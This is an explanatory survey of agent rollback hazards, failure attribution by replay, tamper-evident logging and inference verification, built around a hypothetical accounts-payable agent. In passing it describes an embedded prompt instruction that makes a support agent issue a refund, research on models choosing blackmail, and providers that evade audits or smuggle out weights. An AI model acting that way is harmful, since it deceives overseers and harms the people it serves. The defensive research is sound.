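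E2B avoided the first two failures because it saves disk and memory together, but half of its executions still turned out differently when the agent repeated the steps after the checkpoint. The systems save checkpoints at different times, so the columns cannot be used to rank their safety. Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch in state that could affect the task's outcome, so the percentages include rollbacks that created a hazard but would do no damage.

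The figure for outside effects is low because most of the tasks involved only local files, databases and simulated environments. An accounts-payable agent, by contrast, acts on the outside world whenever it pays an invoice.

The researchers also demonstrated three serious consequences. A coding agent released a malicious program because it relied on a scan that had passed a cleaned version. A mail agent set up forwarding on a real mailbox instead of a test mailbox because the rollback did not undo a later selection stored by the mail service. A LangGraph agent paid an invoice twice on one approval.

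### Paying Hallam twice

Suppose the company requires the office manager to approve each payment. The same double payment could then happen with Hallam's invoice:

1. The office manager approves the €18,400 payment, and the framework saves a checkpoint in which the invoice is approved but unpaid.
2. The agent sends the payment, and the bank carries it out.
3. The agent's program crashes before it saves the bank's answer.
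4. The framework restores the checkpoint. The agent sees an approved, unpaid invoice and pays another €18,400.

The approval is genuine, the checkpoint accurately records the state at the time it was made, and the bank has received two valid instructions. An auditor would find the error only by comparing the approvals with the bank statement.

Marking the invoice as paid before sending the money creates the opposite problem, because a crash between the two steps then leaves Hallam unpaid. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the save came first. Real crashes would seldom fall in that gap, so everyday failure rates would be lower, but reordering the steps does not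 solve the problem.

### Letting the bank recognise a repeat

The usual protection is an idempotency key, such as the saved transaction number that lets a bank recognise a duplicate. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the payments company Stripe returns the original charge if a key is repeated with the same details, and an error if the details differ.

An agent can defeat this protection by making up a new key after the rollback. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank and an agent that wrote a new reference number for each transfer. A duplicate transfer occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without a restore. A key computed from the request's text can fail in the same way if the model words the request differently the second time. The agent's ordinary code should therefore create the key and save it before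 the checkpoint, or derive it from something a rollback does not change, such as the approval number.

Keys work well when the caller keeps them and the server honours them. *RetryBench* (2026) reports that 432 repeated requests with their original keys produced no duplicates in Limbo, the benchmark from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Limbo's duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In the *UndoBench* benchmark (2026), servers that recognised repeated requests in all 12 workflows prevented every duplicate in 960 executions. By contrast, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials, according to a summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026).

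An idempotency key prevents a second payment but does not show whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) isolates this difference by disabling only the step that resolves unclear outcomes after a crash. The system still prevented duplicates, but it could no longer determine what had happened.

Asking the bank may not show whether the payment will go through either. Some of Limbo's requests time out and then take effect 90 seconds later. If the Hallam agent checked after ten seconds, it would find no payment, and sending a new one without the original key could pay the supplier twice. The agent should either repeat the request with the same key or wait and alert a person.

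### Approvals that stay used

In the Hallam example, the rollback also made a used approval available again. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited approvals in ten agent frameworks and libraries and found this fault in five, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Those systems record the approval's use in the state of the run, so restoring an older state erases that record. The approval itself has no one-time number or expiry date.

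A used approval can also authorise an action the approver never saw. In an example from Zheng, Yang and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and a rollback lets an employee reuse that approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. The server rejected every attempt when it also kept its own list of used approvals.

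A safer approval names the exact action. For Hallam, it would include the invoice, the amount, the full account number, a one-time number and an expiry date. If it named the account ending in 4471, the agent could not use it to pay the one ending in 9026. The approver also needs to see these details exactly as the payment tool will use them, because the agent's description may omit one. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models, and no humans, as approvers. Showing the models the exact action instead of the agent's description raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials.

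The approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties an approval to the current state of the task. If the company blocks a supplier after someone has approved its invoice, EffectMatch rejects the payment. It marks the approval as used before the action begins, so a crash cannot make it available again. But if the crash happens just before the payment, the invoice stays unpaid and someone must approve the payment again. For most companies, a late payment is probably easier to fix than a duplicate.

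EffectMatch also compares the changes an action makes with the changes the company approved. On 12 simulated business tasks, it accepted all 36 correct executions and rejected all 117 with a wrong result. It can hold a database change open and cancel it if it doesn't match what was approved. An outside bank may not allow this, in which case EffectMatch can only restrict the request to what the company approved and check the result afterwards.

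### A record that survives the rollback

An effect log is a record of actions with lasting outside effects, kept where a rollback cannot erase it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose checking each new call against the log after a restore. If the call means the same thing as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded answer and the call does not run again. If it differs in substance, for instance in the payee, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. A language model would judge whether two calls mean the same thing. The researchers tested the attacks but not this defence, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker.

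A fixed rule is possible if the log also links each call to the action it belongs to. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give the example of a school that approves the purchase of one laptop. The agent authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to a checkpoint from before the approval to compare another supplier. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment. Their algorithm uses a record that the agent cannot edit, and returns every safe way to continue or a proof that none exists. They prove that a list of calls and approvals without these links is not enough, because it does not show whether a restored "approve purchase" call repeats an old purchase or starts a new one. The guarantee depends on the organisation's rules being complete and on every payment going through the system that keeps the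 record.

Another approach is to delay outside actions. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which it can reverse, from messages and other outside effects, which it holds until it has checked them. *Atomix* (2026) likewise holds irreversible actions until the agent commits to a plan, because a later correction cannot unsend a message. An agent that abandons a plan before then leaves nothing irreversible behind, though it may have other changes to undo. A crash just after an action is released can still leave the outcome unclear, so this method also needs keys and a log.

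### Checking again before continuing

Before a restored agent acts, its code should check current facts instead of relying on saved conclusions. *Matoi* (2026) applies this rule to permissions. The system cannot treat a saved summary of an earlier check as authorisation until it has repeated the check against the current state and separately confirmed that the permission still holds. For Hallam, the code would check with the bank whether the invoice has been paid, reread the purchase order, and confirm that the supplier's account is still on the approved list.

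Vague wording in the saved state makes such checks harder. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their executions whose meaning depended on outside conditions. The most common was "now", which appeared 222 times. If a checkpoint contains the instruction "pay everything due now", its meaning depends on the date of the restore. Saving the date and the invoice numbers avoids this.

A rollback that restores everything correctly may still not fix the original error. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. They judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. If the company returns the Hallam agent to the moment before the payment, the text that led it to choose account 9026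 may still be in its context, and it may well choose that account again.

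## Rerunning from a chosen step to find a cause

Suppose a search of the Hallam recording finds the digits 9026 in two texts that the model read before it paid: the newest of the six emails and one of the two stored notes. Either text alone could have led the model to choose that account, or it might have taken both.

The cause can also lie in a step before the one that does the damage. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, makes the refund call and writes a confirmation. The refund call only carries out the decision the model made one step earlier.

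Developers often ask another language model to read the log and name the faulty step. According to *Causal Agent Replay*, the best accuracy on an early benchmark for this task, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), is about 14%. Some newer results are better. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) report that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each located 54.5% of 55 naturally occurring failures. They also warn against trusting high scores on errors that researchers planted. For one agent, a simple word-based classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs by looking at each step alone.

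*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts also disagree. Three experts annotated 289 logs and differed over the faulty steps in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that models score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. If so, models read logs better than the 14% suggests, but a log can still support several explanations, and choosing between them requires an experiment.

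### Why a successful rerun may be luck

If the suspected step is fixed and the task is run again, the model may choose 4471 by chance even if the fix does nothing. *Repair or Resample?* took 54 successful runs of web tasks by groups of agents and reran each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed. When agents are this unstable, some failed runs will also succeed when rerun without any repair.

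In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages the agent collected did not contain the data. A plain rerun passed without fixing this problem. The agent still lacked the data, but it guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

### Comparing two sets of continuations

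A better experiment holds the prefix, the recorded part of the run before the suspected step, fixed. To test the email, the auditor would:

1. Replay the recording up to the mailbox search, which restores the original time, notes and first model reply.
2. Return the original six emails and run the rest live many times, with a dummy bank and a frozen copy of the orders database.
3. Do the same with the newest email removed.
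4. Compare how often the agent pays 9026 in each set.

The estimated effect of the email is the difference between the two rates, with an approximate 95% margin of error:

$$\hat\Delta = \hat p_u - \hat p_e \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_u(1-\hat p_u)}{n_u} + \frac{\hat p_e(1-\hat p_e)}{n_e}}$$

Here $\hat p_u$ is the rate of wrong payments in the $n_u$ unchanged continuations, and $\hat p_e$ is the rate in the $n_e$ edited ones. Suppose the agent pays 9026 in 46 of 100 unchanged continuations and in 9 of 100 without the email. The effect is 37 percentage points, with a range of about 26 to 48. With ten continuations in each set and counts of 4 and 1, the effect would be 30 points with a range of about −6 to 66, so the auditor could not rule out that the email made no difference.

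Out of every 46 wrong payments made with the email present, at most 9 would also have happened without it, so at least 37, or 80%, depended on the email. The email therefore probably caused Tuesday's error, provided that the model and tools still behave as they did then. The 9% error rate that remains without the email must have another source, perhaps the note.

Cut-point replay also combines recorded and live calls, but it tests whether new code blocks a known bad request, which a single run can show. Finding a cause requires comparison with a set of unchanged reruns, because the outcome varies by chance. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) doesn't make this comparison. It counts a step as responsible if any of three replacements turns the failure into a success. If unchanged reruns from that step succeed 40% of the time, three edits that have no effect would still produce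 at least one success 78% of the time. CausalFlow repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures, but it executed the repaired runs only on the programming benchmark and predicted their outcomes on the other three.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did include such a control. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done badly and tried about six edits on each. Each edit replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and the model then answered the same user messages again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result. Chance alone would have produced some improvements, because they had selected bad outcomes and tried several edits per conversation, so they also replayed a subset from one model, Qwen3-14B, without any edit. The edited versions still did better on average than these unedited replays.

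### Replaying and repairing 536 failures

*Repair or Resample?* uses a tool called SymTrace, which performs a strict replay of a run up to a chosen step and then lets it continue live. The researchers ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up the SymFail dataset.

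Three people independently marked the earliest step at which a correctable error led to each failure, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three all chose the same step in 74% of cases. This is closer agreement than In and colleagues found, perhaps because the SymFail instructions asked for the earliest such step, while In and colleagues deliberately did not tell their experts what perspective to take.

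The first experiment measured how often the same failure happened again:

| | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| In all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Every replayed prefix matched its recording exactly, so the shortfall from 100% has other causes:

- **Short prefixes.** In 71% of cases the prefix had only two or three steps, so replay held little of the run fixed. Its advantage over a full rerun was about 10 points in these cases and 26 points when the prefix had at least nine steps.
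- **Live model calls.** The marked step itself ran live. On one task, three attempts with identical prefixes produced three different unsupported answers.
- **Changed tools.** Wikipedia answered a request in one original run but rejected it in the replay with an error code for too many requests.
- **Grading errors.** A language model judged whether two failures were the same. An audit of 72 verdicts found five clear mistakes, all of them genuine reproductions that the judge had missed.

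The second experiment tested ways to repair the failures. In the targeted method, fixed rules and a language model check the run for symptoms such as a repeated action or a claim that conflicts with a tool result. SymTrace then replays the run up to the first sufficiently suspicious step, adds an instruction describing the symptom, and continues live.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
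| Full rerun, no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since three fresh attempts seldom succeeded. But only reruns from the suspicious steps included specific advice, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of choosing the right step and giving advice. It has no comparison that reruns from the suspicious step without advice, which would measure how much resampling from that step helps by itself.

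Hidden state may also have affected the results. In 70 of the 200 tasks, the agents had to change data on a website. When SymTrace returns a recorded "success" for such a change, it does not make the change again, so in later live steps the agent may look for something that is not there.

### The point of commitment

*Causal Agent Replay* offers five interventions at a chosen step: letting the model choose again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history, or switching to another model from that point on. Removing the Hallam email replaces a tool result. Letting the model choose again changes only the random draw, so it measures how much the outcome could still vary at that step.

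Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, which can make an irrelevant early step look important. In the Hallam run, the model asks for the purchase order and then chooses the account. Suppose that 46 of 100 continuations pay account 9026, whichever of these two steps the auditor reruns from. Compared with the recorded run, which counts as 100% because it paid 9026, both steps appear to have an effect of 54 percentage points, although the request for the purchase order did not affect the choice of account. A new draw after the bank has accepted the payment has no effect. The paper therefore defines the point of commitment as the latest step at which a new draw still has a statistically clear effect, which here is the choice of account. With too few continuations, the rule can miss a small effect at a late step and select an earlier one.

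Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a payment goes wrong only if the model picks 9026 and also skips a confirmation call, and each mistake has a 30% chance of recurring when the model chooses again. The payment always fails if both recorded mistakes are held fixed, fails 30% of the time if one is, and fails 9% of the time if neither is. Redrawing both choices therefore lowers the failure rate by 91 points. Redrawing only one lowers it by 70 points, so the two separate effects add up to 140 points, more than the effect of redrawing both.

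The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, solves this by averaging each mistake's contribution over both orders in which they could be added:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.09)+(1-0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

The two shares now add up to 0.91. In an artificial test with the same total, the tool estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for an irrelevant one.

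The paper validates its methods only on small artificial models with known causes, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. Because replay can be imperfect, the tool reports an action-match rate, which is how often replayed decisions match the recorded ones. The paper gives no figure for this rate, so readers cannot tell how faithful its replays were. According to the paper, a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly when it handles one request at a time.

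### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should claim an agent failed because of something in its history without running this kind of experiment. Someone who reads finished logs may notice that failed runs often contain early errors. Those errors may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may simply produce both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want such claims to come with two things:

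- **Evidence from an intervention.** Researchers restore a saved state, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. A method that reads logs is acceptable if its developers have validated it against such experiments and reported its error rates.
- **A replay certificate.** This is a measured rate of agreement between a restored run with an unedited history and a separately executed reference run. Agreement among restored copies is not enough, as their snapshot experiment showed.

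The certificate needed depends on the claim. A claim about one exact path requires a step-by-step match, while a claim about failure rates requires only that the results of restored and live runs differ by no more than a margin set in advance. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, none of four comparisons matched, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

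They list four kinds of edit: correcting past errors, attributing the same words to a different source, substituting neutral text of equal length, and inserting an error. Each tests a different explanation. Substituting neutral text, for instance, tests whether a long history did harm through its content or only through its length. For changes of source, they cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims from the model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory. The models' rate of explicitly correcting the claims rose by 23 to 93 points. The Hallam agent might also treat 9026 differently in its own note than in a supplier's email.

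According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the intervention methods they examined, including *Causal Agent Replay* and CausalFlow, reports the certificate its claims require. They have not yet applied the standard themselves or run their proposed study of history edits. The standard seems right for research but is hard to apply to an incident. The Hallam run has only one live continuation, so the auditor has no live failure rate to compare with the failure rate of restored runs. The auditor could certify the restore procedure on new test runs in the same setup, but not on the incident itself.

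### Two causes, each sufficient

Suppose either the email or the note is enough to make the agent choose 9026. Removing only the email might leave the error rate at 45%, and removing only the note might leave it at 44%, so an auditor who tests them separately would wrongly conclude that neither caused the error. Removing both might lower the rate to 2%. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces failure the most, but in this case no single correction helps much. Testing every combination of two suspected causes takes four sets of continuations, and ten suspected causes would take 1,024.

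A failure can also have several repairs, so finding that a change to one step affects the outcome does not rule out effects from changing other steps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DoVer* that an agent may attempt a task several times in one run, with a different decisive mistake each time. They reviewed 29 cases from the benchmark on which models scored about 14%, and considered the official answer uncertain in 14 of them.

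### Edits that create unnatural histories

If an edit does not fit the surrounding text, the model may ignore it, so an unchanged outcome is weak evidence that the edited step did not matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a model's written reasoning in scenarios where it could choose to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other runs had little effect on the blackmail rate. The effect was much larger when the model itself generated many possible next sentences and the researchers inserted ones with the intended meaning. For some meanings, blackmail stopped entirely.

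The model can also write a deleted idea again later. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They then found that statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect on its decision to blackmail. So even if the Hallam agent wrote that it chose 9026 because of the latest email, the auditor should still test whether the email caused that choice.

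Other edits conflict with the state of the outside world. If the agent had already changed Hallam's supplier record to 9026 and the auditor corrected only the conversation, the model's history would contain 4471 while the record still contained 9026. Pakhomov and Nijkamp advise restarting from before the change or correcting both the conversation and the record.

The agents may also fail to carry out an instruction that the edit adds. Ma and colleagues told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool to do this. Across their three main datasets, 29% to 67% of interventions were inconclusive.

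### Cost and changed systems

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2}$$

continuations, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two failure rates. Detecting a 10-point difference around a rate of 50% takes about 390 per set. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes nearly 4,700. Testing every step of a 50-step run with 100 continuations each would require about 127,500 model calls. Log readers are still useful for choosing which few steps to test, although a cause they overlook will go untested.

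The model may also have changed since the incident. The SymFail records, for example, contain the name of the requested model but no verified version. An auditor should alternate edited and unchanged continuations so that any change the provider makes during the experiment affects both sets equally. If the provider has retired the model, the auditor has to use a substitute, and the result will only show how the substitute responds to the email.

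If none of 100 unchanged continuations pays 9026, the observed rate is already zero, and removing the email cannot lower it. The original error may have been rare, or the model, the tools or the restored state may differ from Tuesday's. Running more continuations of the same kind will not show which explanation is correct.

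## Logs as evidence for an outside auditor

Replays and live continuations both start from the company's recording, and the company has a stake in what it shows. If 9026 came from a supplier's email, the company may try to recover the money from Hallam. If it came from the agent's own note, the company has nobody else to blame. Hallam's lawyers therefore have good reason to ask why they should believe the file. Their doubts could concern four different properties:

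- **Integrity:** nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the recorder wrote them.
- **Completeness:** every relevant event has an entry.
- **Authenticity:** each entry comes from the party named as its writer.
- **Meaning:** the entry establishes the fact that someone cites it for.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which only the meaning of a log entry is in doubt. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for that email. The log entry may be genuine and unaltered, but the firm's policy accepts only approvals from the server.

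Zhao's remedy is for the firm to define its claim before anyone reads the records. The firm specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the accounts-payable agent, the claim might be that every payment in June went to an account on the approved list. One proven payment to an unlisted account contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every payment and that every payment complied. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

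### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain protects integrity. The recorder gives each entry a hash computed from the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, the symbol $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end, and $H$ is a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that builds its log this way. Three entries from the Hallam run might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

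| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads 9026 in a stored note | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Model requests payment to 9026 | 7c1e | b492 |
| 3 | Bank accepts the payment | b492 | 05da |

If someone at the company changes "a stored note" to "a supplier's email" in entry 1, an auditor who recomputes that entry's hash will get 3f80 instead of the recorded 7c1e, which exposes the change. If the editor also replaces 7c1e with 3f80, entry 2's recorded hash no longer matches, because it was computed from 7c1e. Updating entry 2's hash then causes the same mismatch in entry 3.

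But the company owns the log and can recompute all three hashes in less than a second. The rebuilt chain is consistent, and the only sign of the change is that it ends in a different hash, say 91c6. Deleting the last entry is even easier, since the first two still form a valid chain. An auditor can detect either change only if someone outside the company already holds 05da.

The chain also provides no evidence about events that never reached the recorder. If the agent had made a second payment through a tool that wasn't logged, the three entries would still verify. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists completeness as a non-goal of its tamper-evident log.

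A hash chain can reveal changes only to the details it covers. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, part of the documentation for a program that coordinates agents, describes a chain that leaves out clock times so that a recording and a faithful replay end in the same hash. This makes runs easier to compare, but someone could change a timestamp without breaking the chain.

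### Outside anchors and second records

The company can rule out a later rebuild by anchoring the log, which means giving the latest hash to someone it does not control. If the auditor had received 05da on the Tuesday evening, a chain ending in 91c6 would not match. A log that stays within the company's own systems may show signs of tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers still have to trust the operator.

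Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their log on a public blockchain. They collect events into batches and hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This is the Merkle root, $M_t$. The value they publish for batch $t$ also covers the batch before it:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

The company can prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by revealing the entry and seven hashes, while keeping the other 99 entries private.

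In tests, recording took about 48 microseconds per event and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people. This detection follows from the mathematics, so the time and price figures are more informative. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. For Hallam and the company, a timestamping service that both accept would be simpler.

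Anchoring makes later changes to a log entry detectable, but it does not show that the entry was true when written. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can write false entries and have them anchored. The company could also lose the entries or refuse to hand them over, and an auditor cannot recover them from the hash. Independent custody therefore requires an outsider to hold a copy of the entries as well as the hash, encrypted if necessary.

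To check that the log is complete, an auditor needs a record that the agent does not write. For payments, the bank statement works well because it lists every payment from the account. The auditor matches each payment on the statement to a log entry and each logged payment to the statement, comparing the amount and the full account number. Reading a stored note may leave no independent record, so the evidence about where 9026 came from is weaker than the evidence about where the money went.

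### Checking the model by exact re-execution

The recorded model reply that names 9026 could mislead an auditor in two ways. The company could have edited it, which a signature from the model's provider over the request and reply would expose. The provider could also have run a cheaper model than the one it sold. A signature would not help in that case because, as Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion.

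The most direct check is to run the request again and compare the outputs. Xin and colleagues note that with a deterministic server, anyone who has the same deployment and settings can make this comparison bit for bit. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service built on this idea. Its operators sign hashes of each request and output, and others may challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a committee of verifiers repeats the computation, and the operator loses a deposit unless at least two thirds of them get the same bytes. In the company's own tests, all 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs matched, but none matched between H100s and the older A100.

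Exact replay does not always require a special deterministic mode. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical results from unmodified serving software by recreating the original model, hardware, software setup and number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes while the server is running, and recording it takes one number per step. The method failed for some models quantized to integers, whose kernels added numbers in whatever order the threads finished. The cuDNN routine that varied in Qi and colleagues' tests suggests there may be other exceptions.

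A verifier may not need the original hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that predicts a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, and it matched all 71 million values compared in the attention part of Qwen3-4B. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does the same for matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia GPUs.

Providers handle too many requests for anyone to recheck them all, so Cankaya proposes random samples. If a provider misreports one reply in 1,000, checking 3,200 replies has a 96% chance of finding at least one. Sampling would deter routine cheating, but it gives little evidence about the single reply that paid Hallam, so the auditor has to check that reply individually.

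### Comparing within a tolerance

A verifier that cannot recreate the original conditions has to accept small differences. In the method *TOPLOC* (2025) describes, the provider saves a compact fingerprint every 32 tokens of the 128 largest activations (intermediate numbers the model computes) in the last hidden layer. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values. It rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

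Honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels produced at most 28 mismatches, while altered prompts produced at least 67 and different models at least 125. The paper reports no false alarms or missed cases, although the researchers chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same data. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using the method to check computers run by strangers, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

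A matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model produces these activations when given this text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that it does not show that the model generated the text. A dishonest provider could write "pay 9026" itself, run the declared model on that text and submit a valid fingerprint. TOPLOC also does not detect a provider that generates text with a model that needs less compute and uses the declared one only for the fingerprint, and it may miss small changes to the prompt.

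Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address this by checking the random draw as well. Many servers add a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to each logit $z_i$ and choose the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed knows every $g_i$. If the provider reports token $t^*$ and the verifier would have chosen $\hat t$, the score for that position is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

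The score is zero when they agree, small when rounding tipped a close choice, and usually large when the provider used a different model or seed. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve at false-alarm rates of at most 1%, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Within 300 tokens, the score distinguished honest servers from those running a model compressed to 4 bits, with an area above 0.999. Detecting a compressed KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

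This method does not suit the Hallam question well. A payment request may be only a few dozen tokens long, so it provides little evidence. And if the logits were 18.25 for 9026 and 18.125 for 4471, as in the earlier example, swapping the accounts at temperature zero changes the score by only 0.125. A verifier that tolerates ordinary rounding would probably accept either account.

A cheating provider could also exploit the tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that harmful changes to activations can fall within the normal rounding error of bfloat16, and recommends using at least 32-bit numbers for verification. It adds that a provider would seldom have time to work out such a change before the reply is due. Rinberg and colleagues studied a compromised server that smuggles out a model's weights inside ordinary replies. Shared-seed checks on Qwen3-30B-A3B limited the data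 the server could hide to less than 0.5% of the information it sends.

### Models whose weights are secret

All of these checks require the model's weights. For an open model, a customer can already test a provider by requesting temperature zero and recomputing the reply. But a dishonest provider could recognise such requests as likely audits, send them to the genuine model, and send other traffic to a cheaper one. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) includes this tactic in its list of provider behaviours.

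Customers can also compare many replies statistically without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a test that uses about ten samples per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77% across a range of distortions. The test needs reference weights to verify a model's identity, so with a closed model it can only show whether the service has changed since the customer's earlier samples.

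Song proposes a cryptographic proof instead. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its weights, hidden prompts and settings without revealing them. Each reply comes with a proof that the provider holds a matching computation. Because the proof checks random samples, the default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work, and a provider could still change only the account number in a longer reply without being caught. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU.

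If the Hallam agent used a closed hosted model, the auditor's best evidence is probably a matching copy of the reply from the provider's logs, if the provider kept one.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require a system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. None of these articles requires a company to make its runs repeatable, protect its logs with a hash chain or deposit them with an outside party. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

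The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to Zhao, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list, so the duties would probably not apply to the accounts-payable agent. Accounting and tax laws would still require the company to keep its invoices and payment records, but not its model calls.

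Six months may be too short for an agent with memory. If the agent wrote the note about 9026 in January and used it in September, the company may already have deleted the log of the January run.

Technical standards are still in draft. A September 2026 draft from a working group of the IETF, an internet standards body, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. According to Zhao, its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still omit the recipient's account number. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, finds that none of the main voluntary frameworks for open-source AI guarantees that outsiders can rebuild a model's weights bit for bit.

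### Keeping logs and erasing personal data

A log detailed enough for replay is likely to contain personal data, such as names, email texts and sometimes bank details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep such data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. Its exceptions cover data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. So the company could probably keep the Hallam records during the dispute, but the exceptions would hardly justify storing every email indefinitely in case an auditor wants a replay.

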